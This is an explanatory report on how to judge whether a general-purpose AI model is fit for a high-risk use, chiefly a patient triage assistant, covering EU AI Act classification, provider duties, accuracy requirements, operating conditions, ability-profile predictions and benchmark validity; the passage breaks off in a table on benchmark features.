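# Judging whether a general-purpose AI model is fit for a high-risk use

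## General-purpose models, downstream developers and high-risk uses

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can do many different tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. Researchers also call it a foundation model. Examples include the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Hospital suppliers, banks and law firms build on such models instead of training their own. Some of their products have high-risk uses, meaning work in which errors can seriously harm someone's health, safety, livelihood or rights. Before such a product reaches patients or customers, someone has to judge whether the model is good and safe enough for that specific job, and the organisation that made the model usually isn't the one that does this.

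Suppose a company wants to offer patients an assistant that tells them how urgently to seek care. A patient describes her symptoms and answers a few questions, and the assistant advises her to call an ambulance, see a doctor today, book an appointment for next week or rest at home. The AI system is the whole product, which includes the model, the company's instructions to it, the medical references it can look up, the tools it can use (such as a booking calendar), the filters that block some of its answers, and the screen the patient sees. Two companies can build on the same model and end up with systems that respond differently to chest pain because only one company wrote an instruction about it.

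The model developer is the organisation that trains and supplies the model. The downstream developer is the company that builds the assistant on a model it did not train. The model developer knows how it trained the model and may have tested it widely, but not for a particular job or on this clinic's patients. The downstream developer knows the job and the patients, but it often rents the model over the internet, cannot inspect the training data, and may find that the supplier has replaced the version it tested. It must still decide whether to use the model as planned, restrict the use (for instance to adults, or to advice that a nurse checks before the patient sees it), choose another model, or use no model and leave the work to the nurses who already answer the telephone.

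### How a system enters the EU's high-risk category

European Union law assigns responsibility for part of that decision. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk AI systems". Whether a system falls into this legal category depends on what the system is for, so a model's general capability does not by itself put a system there.

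The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two routes by which a system can be classified as high-risk under Article 6. On the product route, the system is a product covered by EU product-safety law, or a safety component of one, and the product must pass an assessment by an outside body before sale. Medical devices are the most relevant example here. On the list route, the system's intended use appears in Annex III of the Act, which lists use cases in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. The list is exhaustive and can be changed only through a formal amending procedure.

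The patient assistant could be high-risk under either route. Annex III, point 5(d), includes emergency healthcare patient triage systems, which sort patients by urgency. Under the European Commission's draft, triage software follows the product route if it is a medical device and meets that route's other conditions, and the list route if it is not a medical device. The Commission's examples of triage on the list route include a chatbot that triggers emergency medical services and another that judges the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service, both on the condition that the software performs no clinical assessment or diagnosis. An assistant that asks patients about their symptoms and judges how ill they may be probably performs a clinical assessment, which points to the product route. Software that only schedules medical appointments falls outside point 5(d).

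The high-risk list has limits in other sectors too. Point 5(b), as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, except those used to detect financial fraud. It does not cover a bank's system that scores only companies. In the area of justice, the list covers systems that assist judicial authorities or are used in alternative dispute resolution, so a law firm's own research assistant seems to fall outside it, although an invented precedent could cause a client to lose the case. The whole Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A downstream developer whose product is not on the list can therefore infer something about its legal duties, but little about how much harm the product can do. The Commission also stresses that a high-risk classification does not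 prohibit a use.

### Intended purpose, small print and the human in the loop

Classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use for which the provider intends the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for that purpose is in the instructions, the promotional and sales materials, the provider's statements and the technical documentation. The provider assesses the system's classification before putting it on the market, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the assessment.

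This definition is hard to apply to a general-purpose system, because its supplier may describe it as useful for nearly everything. The European Commission says in the draft that if the supplier presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the intended purpose will include those uses, in particular where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the supplier's examples or marketing promote the excluded use. Any limit has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the supplier's materials. Read strictly, the draft would cover a general assistant whose supplier advertises it for health questions and disclaims medical use only in the small print.

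The European Commission is just as firm in the draft that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category, so a triage tool does not escape it because a nurse takes the final decision. The Commission reasons that a person's involvement does not change what the system is for, and that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. Its example is software that listens to emergency calls waiting in a queue and alerts the call-taker to those that seem life-threatening. This software is high-risk even though the call-taker decides what to do.

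Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm, such as those that do a narrow procedural task, prepare for a later assessment, or improve work that a person has already completed. Human involvement can help show that a task is of this kind. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. The examples on the European Commission's *Essential Services* page include two chatbots for benefits officials. One supplies facts such as the applicant's age, which the official must review, and it is exempt. The other answers legal questions about the applicant's case, which materially influences the decision, so it remains high-risk. A company cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting its product into modules that look harmless, because the Commission would assess them as one system if they jointly serve a high-risk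 purpose.

The guidelines are a draft interpretation of the Act. They are not binding as a statute is, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The consultation ran until 23 July 2026, and according to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission has said it will adopt the final text by the end of the year. As far as the public record shows in early December 2026, it has not yet done so, and the wording on general-purpose systems could still change.

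### Who counts as the provider

The Act puts the main duties on the "provider" of the high-risk system. A company that develops the patient assistant and sells it under its own name is the provider from the start, even though another organisation trained the underlying model. The clinic that uses the assistant is a "deployer" and has lighter duties. Model developers have separate obligations, but supplying a general-purpose model does not by itself make them the provider of every system that others build on it.

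A firm that develops nothing can become the provider as well. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the role:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk;
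- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A hospital could meet the last of these without noticing. Suppose it subscribes to a general office assistant whose supplier has clearly and consistently excluded medical use. Someone in the emergency department then writes a page of instructions to make the assistant sort patients by urgency. The hospital has changed the assistant's intended purpose and now has the provider's duties. If the supplier had advertised the assistant for hospital triage, the system would have been high-risk when it was sold, the supplier would have been its provider, and the hospital would have been a deployer (unless it rebranded or substantially modified the product). So the supplier's description of its product helps determine who must prove that it works. Earlier suppliers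 may owe the new provider information and technical access under Articles 25(2), 25(4) and 53, with exceptions.

### An "appropriate" level, and no number

Article 15 sets out what the provider must prove about performance. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it consistently throughout its life. Robustness means, roughly, that performance holds when inputs or conditions change. The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page contains no percentage, maximum error rate or required test. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. In the instructions for use, the provider must declare the system's levels of accuracy and the metrics used. The Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

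There is a reasonable case for omitting a required accuracy figure from Article 15, since the article governs credit scoring, border control and triage, and no single figure could suit all three. But the provider then initially chooses both the metric and the level. If 20 of 1,000 patients need emergency care, an assistant that misses 10 of them and advises everybody else correctly is right 990 times. Its provider could truthfully declare 99 percent accuracy, though the assistant would have misdirected half of the emergencies. An authority would have a strong argument that such a system is not "appropriate", but it could not point to a threshold in Article 15 that the provider had failed to meet. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

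The EU usually fills such a gap with a harmonised standard, a technical document that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a standard whose reference the Commission has published in the Official Journal is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards for high-risk AI are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

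CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard in support of the Act. The standard specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. A quality management system covers how an organisation runs its work, including who is responsible, what procedures staff follow and what records they keep. A company can have such a system and still not know how many emergencies its assistant may miss. The other standards, including those on accuracy and robustness, were still in development in October 2026.

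### The new timetable

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules. Its recitals attribute the delay to the late standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 to systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 to those that enter by the product route. The rules would therefore apply to the patient assistant eight months later if it is a medical device than if it is not.

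A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is subject to them only if its design changes significantly after that date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The amended text does not settle whether a new version of the underlying general-purpose model counts as a significant design change, so a downstream developer whose supplier regularly replaces models cannot tell from the text whether a replacement would end the grace period.

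The other provision concerns products, such as medical devices, that already have their own EU safety law. Where that law protects people at least as well as the AI Act does, the European Parliament and Council allow the Commission to limit the Act's corresponding requirements, including those in Article 15. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

### Two regimes that already ask for evidence

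Some regulators asked for evidence about a stated use well before general-purpose models existed. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether a device is safe and effective for the people and conditions of use named in its labelling, weighing the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. Makers bring many moderate-risk devices to market by showing "substantial equivalence" to a device already lawfully on sale. This requires the same intended use, so a good record in drafting hospital letters would not count as equivalence for triage. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software that advises health professionals, but the exemption does not cover an assistant that advises patients directly.

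That statute does not set a general accuracy figure either. It differs from Article 15 in who examines the evidence and when. For devices that need FDA clearance or approval, the agency reviews the maker's evidence for the particular product before anyone may sell it.

In 2011, guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, made US banks responsible for checking the models they used. It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs, so even a sound model posed a risk if used for the wrong purpose. The supervisors were thinking mostly of statistical tools for pricing and credit, but their advice on bought-in products fits a general-purpose model closely. They expected a bank to validate its own use of a vendor's model, ask the vendor for test results and known limitations,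 and compare the model's outputs with actual results at the bank. If the vendor kept the model's inner workings secret, they told banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the outputs) and on comparison with other models.

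## What fitness for purpose means for a general-purpose model

A version of a system is fit for purpose if it does a stated job well and safely enough under stated operating conditions. Fitness depends on both the system and its use, so a model cannot be fit for purpose on its own. Before judging fitness, an assessor has to name the version, the task, the operating conditions, the users and the required standard.

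Changing any of these can change the answer. An assistant that passed its tests in June may fail them in September because the supplier has replaced the model. The same version may sort adults' symptoms well but babies' symptoms badly. A nurse may notice a mistake that a frightened patient would act on. A clinic with no night service may reasonably accept more errors than one whose nurses answer the phone within two minutes, because its patients would otherwise get no advice. The standard also covers usefulness. No clinic could use an assistant that told everybody to call an ambulance, even though it would never miss an emergency.

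The judgement concerns the model as configured for a particular use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives the example of RobotCorp, a company that runs a coding agent on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp "assures the configured instance, and not the model". Its safety case covers the model together with RobotCorp's own software around it and the agent's permissions. The base model as Google supplies it is part of the environment, which the case depends on but does not assure.

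### Four things that fitness is not

Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions, with a clear question and perhaps several attempts. It is necessary for fitness, since a model that can never recognise a stroke is unfit to assess patients who may be having one. But patients rarely provide favourable conditions, so a model may pass medical examinations and still do badly with a patient who writes "feel funny, arm heavy" and then stops answering.

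Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developer intends. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) objects to treating alignment as safety. In safety engineering, a requirement describes what a system should do, and a safety requirement limits the harm it may cause while doing it. Khlaaf gives the example of a self-driving car that must move into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash. Likewise, a model that its developer intends to be reassuring could behave as intended and harm a patient with a heavy arm by reassuring them.

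Legal compliance is also separate from fitness for purpose. A law firm's AI research assistant can be lawful and still invent precedents, while a triage system may work very well but break the law because its provider never wrote the technical documentation.

In US sales law, section 2-315 of the Uniform Commercial Code creates an implied warranty of "fitness for a particular purpose" when a seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgement to choose them. Lawyers disagree about how far the code's rules on goods apply to software, let alone to model access over the internet. A seller can also exclude the warranty in writing, and model suppliers commonly do so in their terms, so a downstream developer has reason to check its own contract for the clause. The warranty determines who pays if the model turns out to be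 unsuitable. Because a supplier can give or exclude it without testing the model, neither choice is evidence of whether the model is suitable.

### Operating conditions

Operating conditions are the stated limits within which a system is meant to work. Engineers call these limits the "operational design domain", a term from automated driving, where the limits include weather, place and time of day. A car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but unsafe in a city or in snow. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has extended the idea to any AI-based system.

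Khlaaf adapted the idea for general-purpose models, whose limits have little to do with snow, and proposed five categories:

- **Application or domain.** This is the field of use, such as health, law or finance. Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.
- **Users and agents.** These include the end user, the people the output is about, the people whose data trained the model, and any "human in the loop". Khlaaf asks what that human is there to do, since a person who corrects outputs has a different job from one who merely carries the responsibility.
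- **Vector.** This is the part of the system through which harm can arise or an attack can enter: sensors, data, the trained model, the surrounding software, the interface or later maintenance.
- **Protected characteristics.** Age, disability, language and race are among them, because failures often fall unevenly on different groups.
- **Assets.** These are the things the organisation itself could lose, including data, computing power, staff and money.

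The assessor goes through combinations of these categories and asks what could go wrong in each. In one of Khlaaf's entries, a skin-cancer classifier was trained on too few images of darker skin. The domain is health, the vector is the training data, the protected characteristic is race, and the potential effect is a missed cancer. The framework comes from a position paper with three such entries, and Khlaaf did not test whether assessors who use it find more hazards than those who don't. The framework also mixes limits on use (who may ask) with lists of things to protect (the company's computers), and it has no separate place for what the system is allowed to say, so a downstream developer has to add one.

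Choosing the right conditions of use can matter more than choosing a better model. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* that a weaker system with systematic failures can be easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably. Suppose two assistants each advise 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are children. The first gives 50 wrong answers, all to children. The second gives 30, spread evenly across all ages. Among the 900 adults, the first made no errors and the second made 27. If the clinic can restrict the service to adults, it should prefer the first assistant, despite its worse overall score.

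### The patient assistant's specification

The table gives the patient assistant's operating conditions. The particular limits are illustrative, and a real clinic would set them with its doctors.

| Condition | What the assistant handles | What falls outside, and what happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | Registered patients aged 18 or over, asking about themselves | Children, or adults asking for someone else: a nurse takes over |
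| About what | New or worsening physical symptoms that began in the last 14 days | Pregnancy, recent surgery, questions about doses: a nurse takes over. Thoughts of self-harm: a crisis worker takes over at once |
| Language and form | Typed English or Spanish | Other languages, speech or photographs: a nurse takes over, with an interpreter if needed |
| What it may say | One of four levels (ambulance, doctor today, appointment next week, rest at home), a short reason, and the changes that should make the patient seek help sooner | It may not name a diagnosis, recommend a prescription medicine or tell a patient to stop taking one |
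| When it must hand over | Never needed if it can settle on a level within ten questions and no other rule applies | The patient asks for a person, answers conflict, or ten questions are not enough: a nurse takes over. A listed emergency sign: it tells the patient to call an ambulance immediately, then alerts a nurse |
| Which version | One dated version of the model, with fixed instructions, filters and medical references | Any change: the clinic decides what to test again before patients use it |

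When no nurse is on duty, the assistant has no one to hand over to, so the specification must also name an out-of-hours service. The table still lacks the required standard. The obvious comparator (what the clinic would use without the assistant) is the nurses who now answer the telephone.

The rows of such a table also interact. Christensen and colleagues separate an operational design domain's "taxonomy", the list of parameters and their ranges, from its "ontology", the relations between them. For example, a car's speed limits how tightly it can turn. In medicine, a temperature of 38°C is usually a minor matter in a healthy adult but can be an emergency in someone having chemotherapy. Both patients fall within the clinic's specification, and a list of permitted ages and symptoms would not show that the same fever can be more dangerous for one of them. Testing combinations also requires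 many patients. Two languages, three age bands and 20 kinds of complaint make 120 combinations, so a test with 1,000 patients has an average of about eight in each.

Experts tend to forget some conditions when they write such lists from memory. Christensen and colleagues propose deriving the limits from recorded data instead. Each recorded situation becomes an anchor point, and a new situation counts as inside the limits if it is close enough to the anchors. They tried the method on synthetic problems and an aviation case. It requires numerical parameters, so a clinic could apply it to age and temperature but not directly to a message that sounds confused. Reading old call records would still help the clinic find conditions its experts forgot, such as parents often ringing about their children late at night.

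Those parents will not read the specification. A father who types "hot since last night, won't eat" may be describing himself or a baby, and the assistant has to find out which before it gives advice. A limit in the specification protects patients only if the system can detect when someone has crossed it.

### The case against a general verdict

Khlaaf argues that nobody can give a single verdict on a general-purpose model's fitness that holds for every customer. Risk combines the probability of a hazard, a condition that can lead to harm, with the severity of the harm. Hazards and their consequences differ from one use to another. A general-purpose model has no bounded use, so an assessor cannot list its hazards and therefore cannot judge its total risk. Khlaaf writes that the lack of an operating envelope makes evaluation "intractable" because of the "sheer number of applications".

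Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where a regulator approves a particular aircraft design against particular airworthiness requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general. The comparison supports the argument, but it also suggests how assessing a general-purpose model could become tractable. A certified airliner flies thousands of routes that nobody assessed individually, because the same limits on weight, speed and altitude apply on all of them. If researchers could find comparable limits for language models, a single assessment might cover many uses without listing them, so the effort that makes the task "intractable" could fall.

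*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by contrast, says that a safety case can cover more than one use case, and often will cover a widespread deployment in which many users do open-ended things. A safety case sets out, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. Covering such a broad setting is reasonable for some questions. If a model cannot give anyone meaningful help in making a biological weapon, it cannot do so as a tutor or a triage assistant either, so its developer can try to establish this once for all customers. That would not show whether patients with chest pain get the right advice, because what counts as a failure there depends on the use.

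So the argument rules out a general verdict of fitness, because fitness is by definition fitness for a particular use, but it does not rule out every general finding about safety. A downstream developer most needs to know how much of the evidence collected elsewhere it can reuse.

### Failures that recur across uses

Some faults seem to stay with a model across different uses. In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025) start close to Khlaaf's position, calling use "the primary determinant of possible risks". A false summary of a legal contract, for example, may matter far more than a false summary of a film review. But these IBM researchers also assign risks to separate parts of a system, including the model, its training data, its instructions and the context of use. Once an organisation has found that a model invents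 facts, it can avoid the expense of establishing this again for the next product, though it still has to assess the new use and context.

This is a sensible division of labour, but Piorkowski and colleagues proposed a design and did not measure how well findings carry over. A model that invents facts when summarising film reviews will probably also do so when summarising contracts, but the rate may not be the same, because contracts are longer and one word can reverse their meaning. Even at the same rate, the risks would differ, because a false statement in a film review summary misinforms a filmgoer, while a client who relied on a false contract summary may have signed something they did not understand.

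Khlaaf's premise that hazards depend on use therefore needs a small correction. The severity of a failure and the chance that someone catches it in time both depend on the use, but the tendency to fail in a certain way belongs partly to the model. A report that the model invents facts in legal work would give the developer of the patient assistant good reason to test for invented facts in triage, though the absence of such a report would not be a reason to skip the test.

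### Parts that suppliers qualify in advance

Car makers already use safety-critical parts, typically microcontrollers, whose suppliers did not know the final use. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German association of electrical and electronics manufacturers, explains how this works for software.

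The supplier first assumes what a future system will require of the part and what environment the part will work in. It develops and tests the part against those assumed safety requirements, to a stated level of rigour, and prepares the safety case for them. It then gives the customer a safety manual listing the requirements and the "assumptions of use", which are conditions the customer must fulfil. The customer compares the assumed requirements with those of its own system and checks that every assumption holds. If they don't match, the part is unsuitable or the customer must add safety measures. Microchip, a chip maker, likewise tells the firm that integrates its component to verify and fulfil all the assumptions.

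A supplier can therefore justify confidence in a part before anyone knows the final use, but that confidence depends on assumptions about the use. The supplier of a microcontroller assumes limits on how it will be used, and the customer has to check that its own car stays within them.

A model developer could try the same. Its manual might state that, for at least 998 of 1,000 typed English medical notes of up to 2,000 words, the model lists every medicine mentioned, provided the customer does not change certain settings. A downstream developer could compare that claim with its own task far more easily than a general statement that the model is good at medicine.

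One obstacle is that a chip's supplier specifies a function and then builds it, whereas the design of a machine-learning model, as Khlaaf points out, determines how the model learns but not what it learns. The model developer would therefore have to support most of the manual's claims by testing. The other obstacle is unwanted functions. ISO 26262 accepts a part with functions the customer does not need if the customer can ensure that they stay inactive. ZVEI suggests, among other methods, having the compiler remove unused code and monitoring which parts of the program run. The patient assistant's model can also recommend doses of morphine, and a compiler cannot remove that ability, so the clinic has to rely on instructions and filters, which may fail on an unusual request.

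Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) observe in *What's Your Context* that general-purpose AI is already used in safety-critical systems, including clinical conversational assistants, although it can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a particular context. They examine what the supplier and the integrator of a closed model would each need to consider. The car industry's method offers a useful format for the exchange of information between the two, but a model developer would still have to find claims precise enough to put into it.

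### Ability profiles as a substitute for altitude limits

The most ambitious reply to Khlaaf is an attempt to predict how a model will perform on tasks that are new to it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote guides for scoring tasks on 18 demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and understanding other people's minds. Scores for each demand run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. A puzzle about one person's false belief might score 4 on understanding minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning.

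They had a language model apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and then ran 15 models on those questions. For each demand, they plotted how a model's success fell as the level rose, counting only questions whose other demands were no higher. The model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities make up its profile. If a task demands level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the profile predicts that the model will fail and shows which ability is too low.

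Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model to predict whether an AI model would answer each question correctly, using the demand scores and a score for how hard the question is to guess. They evaluated these predictions with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the AI model gets right has a higher predicted score than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In their March 2025 preprint, the average was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Predictors based on the question text did worse on unfamiliar material. The study appeared in Nature on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

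These results weaken the claim that nothing can be said about a model until someone names its use, but they fall far short of what a clinic needs. An AUROC of 0.75 means that the predictor ranks one pair in four wrongly. The predicted success rates on new benchmarks were off by about four percentage points on average. That may be good enough to choose a model for sorting invoices, but if only one dangerous error in 1,000 cases is acceptable, an uncertainty of four points is 40 times the permitted rate. The fall on new benchmarks was also mostly among reasoning models, which now lead the field. The most accurate model in the preprint was OpenAI's o1, which is several generations behind today's best. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the fall to gaps in their collection and a shortage of very hard questions, and a better collection may well improve the figures.

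The definition of ability needs care as well, since success half the time is far below any sensible medical standard. Suppose success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped line of the kind the researchers fitted:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

Here p is the probability of success, d the demand level, a the ability and k the steepness of the curve. At d = a, the probability is one half. For 99 percent success, d must be about 4.6/k levels below a. If the ability is 4 and the steepness is 1.5 (a value chosen for illustration), the model reaches 99 percent only at demands of about 0.9 or below. Under these assumptions, even a model with a strong-looking 4 on its profile would be 99 percent reliable only on the simplest questions.

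Prunty and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, extended the approach in August 2026 by profiling jobs as well as models. They asked 410 employees in six occupational fields to choose their five most important work activities. For each activity, the employees imagined a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five mental abilities it would need most. The researchers profiled six AI systems on 19,535 questions, then calculated each system's suitability for an activity as an average of its abilities, weighted by the employees' points.

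Prunty and colleagues used the geometric mean, which lets strengths partly compensate for weaknesses. If medical knowledge and noticing what a patient has left out are equally important, a system at 4 and 4 scores √(4 × 4) = 4, and so does a system at 16 and 1. The second system knows a lot but would miss the heavy arm if the patient did not mention it. Scoring each system by its weakest ability would give 4 and 1, which fits triage better. Prunty and colleagues also examined other rules, and they say that the score compares systems without testing whether any of them meets a required level. They offer it as a way to choose which systems to pilot. None of their six fields was clinical.

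Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, got a less encouraging result with a related method. They also represented each model by several hidden abilities, but inferred a question's demands statistically from its text. Across 11 sets of questions, their predictions worked well when the training and test questions came from the same set. When the sets differed, the method could still rank models on a given question to some extent, depending on how similar the sets were, but its predictions of which questions a given model would get wrong fell much closer to chance. The paper summarised these results by the 90th percentile across models, so nine in ten models did no better than the reported figure.

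The two kinds of prediction have different uses. Ranking models on a question helps a clinic choose between suppliers. Predicting which questions a model will get wrong would help it decide which patients to send to a nurse, but these predictions transferred poorly. Zhou and colleagues did better on unfamiliar tasks with scoring guides written by people, so the weakness may lie partly in the statistical description of the questions. Shang and colleagues still warn against substituting such predictions for direct testing on representative data. Ability profiles are good for deciding what to test first, but they do not yet provide a limit on safe use comparable to an aircraft's altitude limit.

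### Common criteria from the ITU

*Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025) is an international standard from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, issued as Recommendation F.748.77. It sets out a workflow for assessing foundation models and a framework of domains and dimensions. The dimensions include functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and real-world applicability. ITU approved the standard on 14 December 2025 and published it on 11 March 2026, according to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*. An earlier ITU recommendation, F.748.44 of March 2025, covers benchmarks and groups its requirements under understanding, generation, reasoning and knowledge, together with reliability and robustness.

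Shared criteria help a buyer compare two models that different laboratories have tested, and they do not conflict with the argument against a general verdict. By CADE's account, the workflow starts with an analysis of the assessment's requirements, which have to come from a particular job. Accuracy is worth measuring for both a film recommender and a triage assistant, but which errors matter and how many are acceptable depend on the job.

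### One model, two hospital jobs

A hospital might use the same version of a model to draft the discharge letters that patients take home, which a doctor reads and signs, and to power an assistant that advises patients directly. The supplier, the training data and the model's faults are the same in both uses, so if a general verdict on the model's fitness can hold across different uses, it should hold across these two.

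Suppose tests find that, in both jobs, the model omits an important fact in one case in 100. If the doctors catch eight of every ten omissions, two faulty letters in 1,000 leave the hospital. Nobody checks the advice to patients, so ten patients in 1,000 receive faulty advice. If the doctors are in a hurry and catch only two in ten, the letters are nearly as bad as the advice, with eight faulty ones in 1,000, even though the model has not changed.

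Drafting letters can be the riskier use. A wrong dose of a blood thinner in a discharge letter can pass into the family doctor's records and be repeated on prescriptions for months, whereas a patient who gets poor advice about a sore throat may ask again the next day. The hospital has to compare particular failures in each job rather than rely on the label "administrative" for one of them.

The two jobs also overlap. Discharge letters often end with advice on when to come back, such as if a wound becomes hot or a fever develops. When the model writes this advice, it is telling a patient who has just had surgery how urgently to seek care, and the patient assistant's specification excludes such patients. An assessor who approved "letter drafting" as a single task could approve this advice without noticing. The hospital could use the same evidence on omitted facts in both assessments and still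 reach separate decisions. It might accept the model for the body of the letter, use doctor-approved text for the closing advice, and keep the patient assistant out of use until it has passed its own tests.

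## What benchmark scores show about performance in use

Benchmark scores are the easiest evidence for a downstream developer to find about a general-purpose model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so anyone can compare models on the same material. A model developer might report that its model correctly answers 95 percent of the questions on a medical licensing exam. A clinic could do much less testing if it could infer from such a score how well its own assistant will do with patients.

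Inferring a model's ability from its benchmark score depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test score is evidence of what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea because they cannot observe a trait such as extraversion directly and have to estimate it from questionnaire answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. To most people, a model's score on a particular set of mathematics problems matters only as an indicator of whether the model can do mathematics.

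Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Four of them bear on the clinic's decision:

- **Content validity** is the degree to which the tasks cover every important part of what the test is meant to measure. A triage test with 300 questions on chest pain and none on rashes has poor content validity, however good the questions are.
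- **Ecological validity** is the degree to which the test resembles the real setting. An exam question that gives the patient's age, pulse and symptoms in a tidy paragraph does not resemble a message that reads "feel funny, arm heavy".
- **Predictive validity** is the degree to which scores predict later performance. If a clinic tests five assistants in March and pilots all five until June, the test has predictive validity if the assistants with the highest scores misdirect the fewest patients.
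- **Criterion validity** is the degree to which scores agree with another measure that people already have reason to trust, such as the verdict of doctors who read the models' answers.

*Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 71 models by their results on 1,100 medical exam questions and compared this ranking with rankings from other benchmarks. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.51 for a medical safety benchmark that covered 14 of the models, so the two rankings agreed on about three pairs in four. It was −0.30 for a benchmark of summarising clinical notes, also with 14 models. The negative result may be due to chance because so few models were compared, but a hospital choosing a model to draft discharge letters would have no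 reason to rely on the exam ranking.

Luo and colleagues also checked whether the questions under each topic measured a single ability. They started with 100 questions per topic and dropped those on which the models' results did not vary with the topic's main underlying factor. For most topics, between 55 and 69 questions remained. Only 31 remained for "Communication skills", which suggests that its score mixes several things. Without this check, a clinic might have taken that score as a sign of how well a model talks to patients.

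### The argument from a score to a service

Someone who moves from "the model scores 95 percent on the test" to "the model will do well in our service" relies on four premises:

1. The test items represent the cases that the service will receive.
2. The format of the test matches the way people will interact with the system.
3. The metric tracks the outcome that matters.
4. Nothing has inflated the score.

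The argument also takes for granted that the clinic will run the same version, with the same instructions and filters, that somebody tested.

A small calculation shows how much the first premise can matter. Suppose a model gives the right advice for 98 percent of clearly described cases and 60 percent of vague ones. If 92 percent of the test items are clear, the model scores 0.92 × 98 + 0.08 × 60, or about 95 percent. If half of the clinic's patients describe their symptoms vaguely, the same model is right 79 percent of the time, even though every number in the developer's report is accurate.

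A score can mislead even if only one of the premises fails. The second premise fails when the test supplies all the facts in one prompt but the service has to get them by questioning a patient. The third fails when an assistant advises 990 of 1,000 patients correctly but misses half of the emergencies, because those errors barely lower overall accuracy even though they can kill people. The fourth fails if the test questions were in the model's training data.

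### How researchers build benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how well published benchmarks support these premises. They began with 46,114 papers published through 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper the reviewers answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its designers concluded.

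| Feature | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
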